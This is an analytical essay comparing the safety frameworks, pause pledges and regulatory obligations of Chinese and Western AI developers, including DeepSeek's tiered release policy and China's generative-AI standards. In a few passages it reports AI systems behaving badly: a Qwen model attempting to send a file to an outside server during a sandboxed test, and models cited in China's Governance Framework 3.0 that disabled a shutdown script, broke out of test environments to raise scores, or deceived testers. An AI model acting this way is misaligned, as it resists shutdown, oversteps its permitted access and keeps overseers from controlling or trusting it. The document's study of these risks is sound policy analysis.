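# Safety practices of Chinese and Western AI developers, and whether industrial safety culture predicts them

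## The developers, the terms and the question

Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nearly all of the strongest come from companies in the United States and China. The abilities that make these models useful can also help someone break into a computer network or work towards a chemical weapon. A model working on a task also sometimes does things that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Developers try to limit these dangers by testing their models, training them to refuse some requests and holding back what they judge too risky. Companies differ considerably in how much of this they do.

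People disagree about whether Chinese developers take less care than Western ones. In early 2026, Chinese industry insiders in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* responded to critics that Chinese companies reduce the risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. Some critics use China's record of accidents in mines, factories and transport to predict how its AI companies will behave.

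### The companies

Four of the seven main Chinese developers are young companies that do little besides AI. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model set off the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, at the chip maker Nvidia, according to Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues' *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Z.ai, still often called by its former name, Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Moonshot, in Beijing, makes Kimi. MiniMax makes both language models and video generators. The other three are the internet giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes Doubao, which was China's most used chatbot in mid-2026 with 155 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026). Tencent owns WeChat and also backed the funding round of at least $12 billion that DeepSeek was raising in October, according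 to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

On the Western side, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT and the ChatGPT app) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) build the leading models. Meta is best known for Llama, which many Chinese developers used as the basis for their first models. xAI makes Grok. Mistral, which is French, is the only one of the six without an American owner, so "Western" here mostly means American.

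Any such list leaves out some developers, such as Xiaomi, the phone maker, which had the top-ranked freely downloadable model in October 2026 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#25)*). The companies also differ greatly in size. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models (CAISI, 2026). A company with that income has less to spend on safety staff than Google or Alibaba, wherever it is based, so if we ignore size when comparing companies, we may mistake a lack of money for carelessness.

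### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, use and modify. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026, so anyone with enough computers can now run it without asking Moonshot. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's app or its API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the developer's machines. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall their copies, and they can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

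Most strong Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. In one ranking from December 2025, 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meinhardt and colleagues found only one other non-Chinese model in the top 25, from Mistral. By July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China Focus*, 2026).

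There are exceptions on both sides. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Its predecessor, from August, was the first "Max" model whose weights Alibaba released, according to a post on the Korean PyTorch forum (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026), so that release may turn out to be the exception among Alibaba's flagships. In America, the startup Reflection released Beam in the autumn. Brand and Lambert rate it the strongest American open model under a permissive licence, though not the smartest open model available.

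Observers disagree about why Chinese companies release so many open models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. Meinhardt and colleagues put more emphasis on the companies' own motives, such as credibility among researchers and pressure from rivals who had already opened their models, and treat government support as substantial but not decisive. On either account, most developers did not choose openness as a safety policy, but it affects which safety measures they can still use. An apparent difference between Chinese and American models may therefore be a difference between open and closed ones.

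### How far apart the models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models by how many months later a Chinese model reaches the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one scale of capability, found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and always by between four and 14. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months in April 2026. CAISI's scale draws on item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. An extra 200 points on that scale triples the odds of solving a task, so if one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty (odds of one to one), a model 200 points higher would solve three quarters of them (three to one).

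Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. On a broader index, it came third, behind those two models. But the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and The Decoder reported that K3's cybersecurity results were consistent with that estimate.

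Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent, but that figure measures performance, not time, and a few percent can represent several months of progress. The gap also depends on the task. In June, Huxiu's commentator judged Chinese models close to level in Chinese conversation and document reading but one to two years from catching up on long, complicated programming jobs. By November, the programming estimate looked too pessimistic on at least one test of such work, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Charts that Alibaba published showed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Alibaba's own Qwen4-Max at 48.5. It is also uncertain whether the gap is narrowing. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models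 may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.

A lag of four to eight months is a fair summary of most of these figures, though some tasks fall well outside that range. The House committees argue that the assumption of a six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is a September 2026 report by an American developer that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so this example changes the estimate less than the committees' wording suggests. But it does make the lag a poor excuse for not testing, because a model well behind the frontier can still have abilities that another company has decided to withhold from general release.

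### Terms

If someone asks a model for working code to break into a hospital's records system and it declines, that is a refusal. A model's refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that it declines. Over-refusal is declining harmless requests that look like harmful ones, such as a hospital technician's question about how to lock intruders out. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get round the training that makes a model refuse. For example, someone might get the break-in code by asking for it as a prop for a novel.

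A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do dangerous things, or whether its safeguards stop it from doing them. For instance, CAISI scored Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in turning software flaws into attacks. CAISI pointed out that the score has a wide margin of error because there are so few tasks, and the same caution applies to many results in this field.

Developers write about such tests in two kinds of document. In a safety framework, published before the model, the company states which dangers it tests for, which results it counts as too dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces them. For example, it might commit not to release a model that can attack a hospital network unaided until outside testers have tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. In a system card, published with the model, the company reports its results, such as how many attack tasks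 the model completed and how many harmful requests it refused. A company can have either document without the other.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both AI safety and AI security. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, describes safety as protecting people from the harm an AI system may cause, by accident or misuse, and security as protecting the system from people who attack it. Security covers stolen weights, leaked data and physical access to buildings. Where a Chinese text doesn't make clear which meaning is intended, Concordia AI translates the term as "AI safety/security".

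The word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and one announcement shows the trouble this causes. On 23 November 2026 Z.ai opened its new model GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service and said that the API would follow after an *anquan* assessment, with the weights to come later "in a responsible manner", as Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported. Nine days later Z.ai opened the API, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). Western developers call this a staged release, in which some users get access before others, with a check in between. But the assessment could have been a test of whether GLM-5.4 helps people build weapons, a check for politically forbidden content, or a search for vulnerabilities in the API. An English-speaking reader will probably think of the weapons test if the translation is "safety assessment" and of the API if it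 is "security assessment".

Counting documents therefore misleads in both directions. A search for *anquan* in a Chinese company's policies finds many items that an American company would class as data protection or content moderation, which may make the Chinese company appear to do more on safety than it does. In 2024 Concordia AI found that Chinese industry associations had set up several *anquan* projects that focused mainly on content and data, not the dangers of the most advanced models. But excluding all such material would also be wrong, because some problems involve both safety and security. A jailbreak, for example, is an attack on the system and also a way to misuse it.

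*Anquan* is also used outside computing. Workplace safety, in a coal mine or a chemical plant, is called *anquan shengchan*, roughly "safe production". A Chinese official who speaks of *anquan* may mean any of these senses.

### Conduct, behaviour and record

In this debate, "safety" can refer to developer conduct, model behaviour or a national safety record. Developer conduct includes a company's policies, tests, disclosures, hiring and release decisions. Model behaviour is what a model does when somebody uses or tests it. A national safety record covers deaths and injuries in a country's mines, factories and transport, and is not the record of any AI company.

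Alibaba illustrates the difference between a developer's conduct and its models' behaviour. At the launch of Qwen4-Max, the company said it had kept training data on finding and repairing software flaws, removed data meant to sharpen attack skills, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A few weeks earlier, the Canadian developer Cohere had said that another Qwen model, the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment. Stan reports both statements. Cohere sells competing models, and the two Qwen models are different, so the incident does not prove that Alibaba's description of its training is false. But finding out how Qwen4-Max behaves requires testing it, because the description covers only how it was trained.

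Conversely, a company with poor safety conduct may release a model that behaves decently. It may test nothing, yet its model may refuse most dangerous requests because it was trained on answers from a more cautious rival's model. When CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship in DeepSeek's models in 2025, it was describing the models' behaviour. Establishing how many people at DeepSeek worked on safety, or what they had tried before release, takes other evidence.

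The accident argument is that Chinese AI companies will be careless with AI because they grew up in China and share the habits of its other industries. On this view, the rate of deaths and injuries in Chinese mines, factories and transport shows how little weight safety gets in China when it conflicts with speed or cost.

Industrial safety culture can predict AI developers' safety practices only if a country has something like one safety culture, and if its habits carry over from coal and railways to software. Safety culture here means the shared values and habits that determine how much weight organisations give to safety. Both conditions are claims about how organisations work, so testing language models cannot settle them, but accident statistics and several decades of research on industrial safety provide direct evidence.

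## What developers promise in writing

Written promises are the easiest part of AI companies' behaviour to compare. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks for these companies in 2023. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None was Chinese. DeepSeek published a framework a year later, and by then four of the American companies had weakened the most demanding promise in theirs.

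### The parts of a safety framework

A complete framework specifies a danger, a threshold, a test, a required response and someone who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework specifies all five. The version described here dates from April 2025 and still applied in June 2026.

OpenAI tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It lists a danger only if it can trace a path from a model's abilities to severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices.

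OpenAI sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it gives meaningful help in making a known weapon to a novice, defined as anyone with basic training in a relevant subject. OpenAI measures the help against what the same person could have done with the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT. If OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single step looking large. A model reaches the upper threshold, "Critical", if it enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous agent, or if it can run the whole production process through laboratory equipment without a human.

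The test has to show what the model can do at its best. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may still be able to answer them well, so the leading developers also test versions without that training. They can ask the model difficult laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of experts. A more direct method is an uplift trial, in which some novices plan a task with the model's help and others plan it without. OpenAI's "High" threshold concerns the difference this help makes. Yet the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run uplift trials on the flagship models in its index, so decisions about this threshold rest mostly on indirect evidence.

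If tests show that a new model has reached "High", OpenAI must not deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and it must protect the weights from theft while development continues. At "Critical", it needs safeguards against the danger itself during development, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the account of how the harm could come about. But the company's leadership can override the group, and the Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove that power. Who makes the final decision matters a great deal, because "sufficiently minimized" leaves a lot to judgement.

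Other frameworks define catastrophe differently. xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and Google DeepMind gives no number. METR found that only nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's and Nvidia's policies had no capability thresholds and focused more on risks in particular fields of use.

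### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese commitments

Most of these frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments organised. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, agreeing to publish such frameworks, and four more signed later. Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) reports that the organisers had approached several Chinese developers before the summit, but only Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed there. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025 (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

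Two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Z.ai or from Mistral, which had also signed. So both a Chinese and a Western developer failed to publish the frameworks they had promised.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a text of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, which thus signed both texts. The AI Industry Alliance, a trade group that the industry ministry guides, sponsored the commitments, and the ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced them. The table compares the two texts, using Singer, Concordia AI and clauses that the Future of Life Institute quotes. The Chinese clauses it quotes come from a version last updated in July 2025.

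| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and plan the steps to take there | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Testing | Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) for severe threats | Red-teaming; tests of reliability in fields such as healthcare, finance and law; assessment of misuse in frontier fields |
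| Organisation | Internal structures responsible for safety | Dedicated safety teams with resources |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Data protection; regular simulated attacks on the company's own systems |
| Open-source releases | No specific line | Appropriate safety measures |
| Transparency | Publish a framework; disclose what models can and cannot do | Greater transparency and outside oversight |
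| Research | Study the risks of large models; use AI on global problems | The same, with attention to AI agents and robots |

Singer stresses the similarities between the texts, including some identical wording, and concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. That is a fair reading of the rows on testing, organisation and research, but the texts differ in the first row. Companies that signed in Seoul promised to name the results they would not accept and to plan for them, whereas a company could keep every Chinese pledge in the table without naming any result that would stop a release. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text goes further on data and infrastructure, as one would expect of a document about *anquan*.

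Neither text has an enforcement mechanism, but CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test datasets. Concordia AI notes that CAICT also referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of assessing risk. The ministry's backing also gives the pledges more weight than their voluntary form suggests. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge that later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a Chinese company might reasonably expect the newer pledges to shape future law.

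### The Shanghai framework

The most detailed Chinese framework of 2025 came from outside the big companies. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI. The framework uses red lines to mark outcomes that nobody should tolerate, and yellow lines as early warnings tied to concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes. To draw the red lines, its users consider together where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible.

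The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green-zone model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. A developer with a red-zone model should suspend development, deployment or both until the developer has reduced the risk. For instance, a model that can copy itself to other machines in tests might cross a yellow line well before it could copy itself against an operator's wishes.

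In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reported that none of the 18 models evaluated under this scheme crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, however, the lab could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone.

The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the lab could assign each model to a zone but could not delay or withdraw any of them. The framework binds a commercial developer only if the developer chooses to adopt it. It shows that Chinese researchers have worked out what a red line for AI would involve, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek or Alibaba would stop at one.

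### Which Chinese companies have a framework now

When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, none of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published a framework. DeepSeek has since published a summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, released on 3 December and described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and by several Chinese outlets.

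DeepSeek's policy has the same five parts as OpenAI's. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. The company tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work. It separates capabilities from tendencies because a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. It also assesses releases through its own website and API separately from releases of weights (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). Filters on DeepSeek's servers are not included with the weights, so the company must test a model without those filters before releasing its weights. This is a sensible rule for a developer of open-weight models, though a company with only closed models would not need it.

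The threshold works differently from OpenAI's. In each area of danger, DeepSeek sorts a new model into one of three tiers by comparing it with models that already exist:

- **L1:** the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights once the model passes the usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close the risk comes to its red lines, add safeguards and get approval from a new ethics committee.
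- **L3:** it matches or beats the best models of any kind. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the committee approves and a written internal record shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as security, legal and product, and may invite outside experts.

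A model can drop a tier without becoming any less dangerous. If DeepSeek has a model in L2 for cyberattacks and Alibaba then publishes the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1. One defence is that once anyone can download an equally capable model, a second one adds little to the danger. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids that problem, at least on paper. DeepSeek also keeps the record for an L3 model internal, so outsiders cannot check the margin. Even so, DeepSeek has now publicly committed to conditions for withholding weights, which it had not done before, even when it signed the 2024 commitments.

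No comparable document is known from the other six main Chinese developers. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) writes that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have "reportedly" disclosed new restrictions against misuse. Such restrictions may well make a model safer, but disclosing them is not the same as publishing a framework.

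In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. An internal email listed its work, including safety tests, training and risk monitoring, and the department is also to build a comprehensive safety framework, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). It also covers the safety of AI agents and the danger of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yan Lin runs the department and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The existing Responsible AI team and part of the chat team moved into it, according to *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (吕, 2026).

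Seed also advertised for ten researchers, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised the department computing power comparable to what its model-building teams get. It said it would seek independent testing. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) called this a rare public disclosure by a major Chinese developer. The promise of computing power is perhaps the most significant, because safety researchers can test little without it, but only ByteDance can see whether the department receives it.

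The Chinese newspaper The Paper described Seed as the first leading Chinese AI lab with a standalone department for safety and alignment. This claim is about the department's rank. Other Chinese developers also employ safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for dedicated teams. ByteDance had already taken a similar step in 2026. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a separate top-level department at the same level as Seed. Its name pairs safety with data, so its work may be closer to what English speakers would call security.

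### The retreat from pause pledges

In their early frameworks, Western developers promised testing and safeguards, and also promised to stop if a model became too dangerous and they could not reduce the risk, whatever their rivals did. Meta wrote in its July 2025 framework that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development".

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such pledges, in the judgement of the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers. The changes were not identical:

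- **Anthropic** had promised to pause on its own if necessary. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promises only to consider a pause, and makes that depend on what competitors do.
- **OpenAI** left itself room, in the April 2025 version described above, to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- **Google DeepMind** had pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer judged that it has in effect voided them.
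- **Meta** replaced its framework in April 2026 with a longer one. Reviewers credited it with better analysis of how harm might come about, but found its commitment to pause weaker.

The case for such conditions is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if a less careful one takes the lead. The careful company would lose money and influence, and the dangerous model would arrive anyway. The objection is that every leading developer can say this of the others. One reviewer described the result as a rule for all of them, under which a company need not be strict when its competitors aren't. If each waits for the rest, the pledge never takes effect, and it fails in the situation the companies wrote it for. DeepSeek's tiers have the same problem, because there too what a company allows itself depends on what others have already done.

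The Institute is not neutral here, since its index gives companies credit for endorsing the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. But readers can see the change in Anthropic's policy in the texts, whatever they think of pauses, and the Institute still ranks Anthropic's framework as the most detailed of the nine companies'.

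In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support one. All three want other leading developers, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. They have not defined what would start or end a pause. A developer with a weaker pledge may still be cautious in practice. 刘 notes that in November, OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model.

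### Private practice and promises that change

A company may also do more than it publishes. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had quietly assessed the risks its models pose to public safety and social stability, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the scope and timing of the work are unknown. The research firm SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases by nine Chinese developers, but China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) points out that the companies may have tested some of those models in private.

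Safety testing can make a model safer even if the developer never publishes it, so a comparison of companies should record unpublished practices as "unknown". Assuming they don't exist would be unfair to Chinese developers, some of whom may have political reasons for silence. Chang and Hsiao cite experts who say that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. But if unpublished practices counted as much as published ones, any company, Chinese or Western, could get credit for claims that nobody can check. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, so its low marks for Chinese developers partly reflect how little they disclose.

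Anyone can read a published promise, but the company can rewrite it. All twelve policies in METR's survey provide for updates, and they should, because a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. A change deserves more suspicion if it loosens a limit that the company's models are about to reach, or if the stated reason is a rival's behaviour rather than new evidence about the danger. The second concern applies to the pause pledges. Discussing DeepSeek's new policy and those of its competitors, 刘 similarly says it remains to be seen whether companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interest.

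Still, a promise that a company can rewrite is better than none. Anthropic's critics could object to version 3 because they had version 2 to compare it with. If DeepSeek dropped an internal rule in 2025, nobody outside the company would know. California also requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company there must keep its promise until it changes it.

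## What the law requires

A Chinese company needs state approval before it can open a chatbot to the public in China, while an American company needs no such approval at home. People often defend Chinese developers on this basis, saying that they promise less because the law already requires more of them. This defence works only if the law makes them test for the dangers that Western safety frameworks cover.

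### How a chatbot reaches the public

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have been in force since August 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that the Measures govern these services directly, while more technical documents set out what companies have to do. Under the Measures, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a safety assessment and a registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, that covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

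The company applies to the CAC's provincial office with its assessment, keyword list and test questions. The provincial office runs its own tests and forwards the application to Beijing. The CAC publishes the names of the services it accepts. If the company had built its chatbot on a model that another firm had registered, it would go through a simpler local procedure.

The assessment follows a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025), its entry in an official catalogue, lists it as "recommended", so companies have no formal duty to follow it. But the standard's introduction names registration as one of its uses, and a company that ignores it risks failing to register with the CAC. The drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, which have to pass the assessment themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the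 full text into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Before collecting training data from a source, the Hangzhou company must sample the source and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, an assessor who manually reviews at least 4,000 items should find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. The company then tests the model with three banks of questions.

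| Test | Minimum size of the bank | Questions drawn for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The model is tested on 300 questions from each refusal bank. It must decline at least 285 of the questions it should decline and no more than 15 of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A developer therefore can't pass by training a model to avoid all questions about Chinese politics.

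The content test uses the model's unfiltered output, so a company can't make up for a badly trained model with a list of banned words. But a model can pass even if up to one in ten of its answers fails. That limit may be tolerable for biased remarks, since filters and monitoring staff can catch some of them, but it would be far too lenient for instructions on making a nerve agent. The standard also specifies the size of the question banks much more precisely than the difficulty of the questions.

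After launch, the company must update its keywords weekly and its question banks monthly, employ people to monitor the service, and repeat its assessment after any important change to the model. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### What the 31 risks cover

The standard groups risks under five headings. The first, violations of "socialist core values", mixes political offences with content that most countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism. The table below lists the two kinds in separate rows. The minimum question figures are for the bank of 2,000 questions, and the keyword figures are for a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company must also build.

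| Kind of risk | Categories | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political: subversion, harm to national security or image, separatism | 3 | 150 | 600 |
| Extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, other illegal content | 5 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 100 | None |
| Violations of personal rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 | None |
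| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 | None |
| Catastrophic misuse: weapons, hacking, loss of control | 0 | 0 | None |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions. Plainly political categories account for 13 percent, or 35 percent counting everything under "socialist core values", while discrimination accounts for 40 percent. Most of the required questions concern harms that a Western content moderator would recognise. However, CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) concludes that such standards reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party objects to, and the order of the headings and the number of keywords support that reading.

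No category explicitly mentions weapons, hacking or loss of control. A question about making a bomb could come under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", but a company could fill both quotas without asking about pathogens. It could use the remaining 870 questions to test for these risks, but the standard doesn't require it to.

The rules also apply only to services that generate content for the public in China. Posting a model's weights on an American website is not in itself such a service, and neither is using the model inside the company. So the Hangzhou company needs approval for its chatbot, but these rules alone would not stop it from publishing the same model's weights.

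### The Governance Framework

The dangers missing from the standard appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the same national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has updated every September since 2024. The first version was closer to a declaration of goals and principles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, but it already mentioned AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario.

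Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. Alongside the usual concern with content, it responded to the spread of open-source models and to new models that reason at length, and it covered effects on jobs (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

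According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, and released it on 14 September 2026. The most visible addition is a separate risk category for agents, which are models that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions, with an appendix on how to manage that risk.

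TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists specific loss-of-control risks, including models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, or hide what they can do. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads. Western safety frameworks raise much the same concerns.

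Not everyone who advises the Chinese government considers the risk of losing control of very advanced AI urgent. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

The versions before 3.0 had already listed the danger that AI could help people without expertise obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 appeared, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI and biology.

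Version 3.0 criticises open models because their safeguards can be removed, and closed models because the developer alone sets the rules and outsiders can hardly check them. It also prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open models, according to a state television interview that 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) reprinted.

None of this is binding. In the same interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the Framework is guidance, not compulsory law, but that regulators can also use it as a ruler to measure companies. A company would therefore be unwise to ignore it, but doesn't break the law just by failing to test whether its model resists shutdown. The testing system the Framework envisages is also unfinished. One official described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*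 (2026), another official, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, said that routine professional testing of models' safeguards was still urgently needed.

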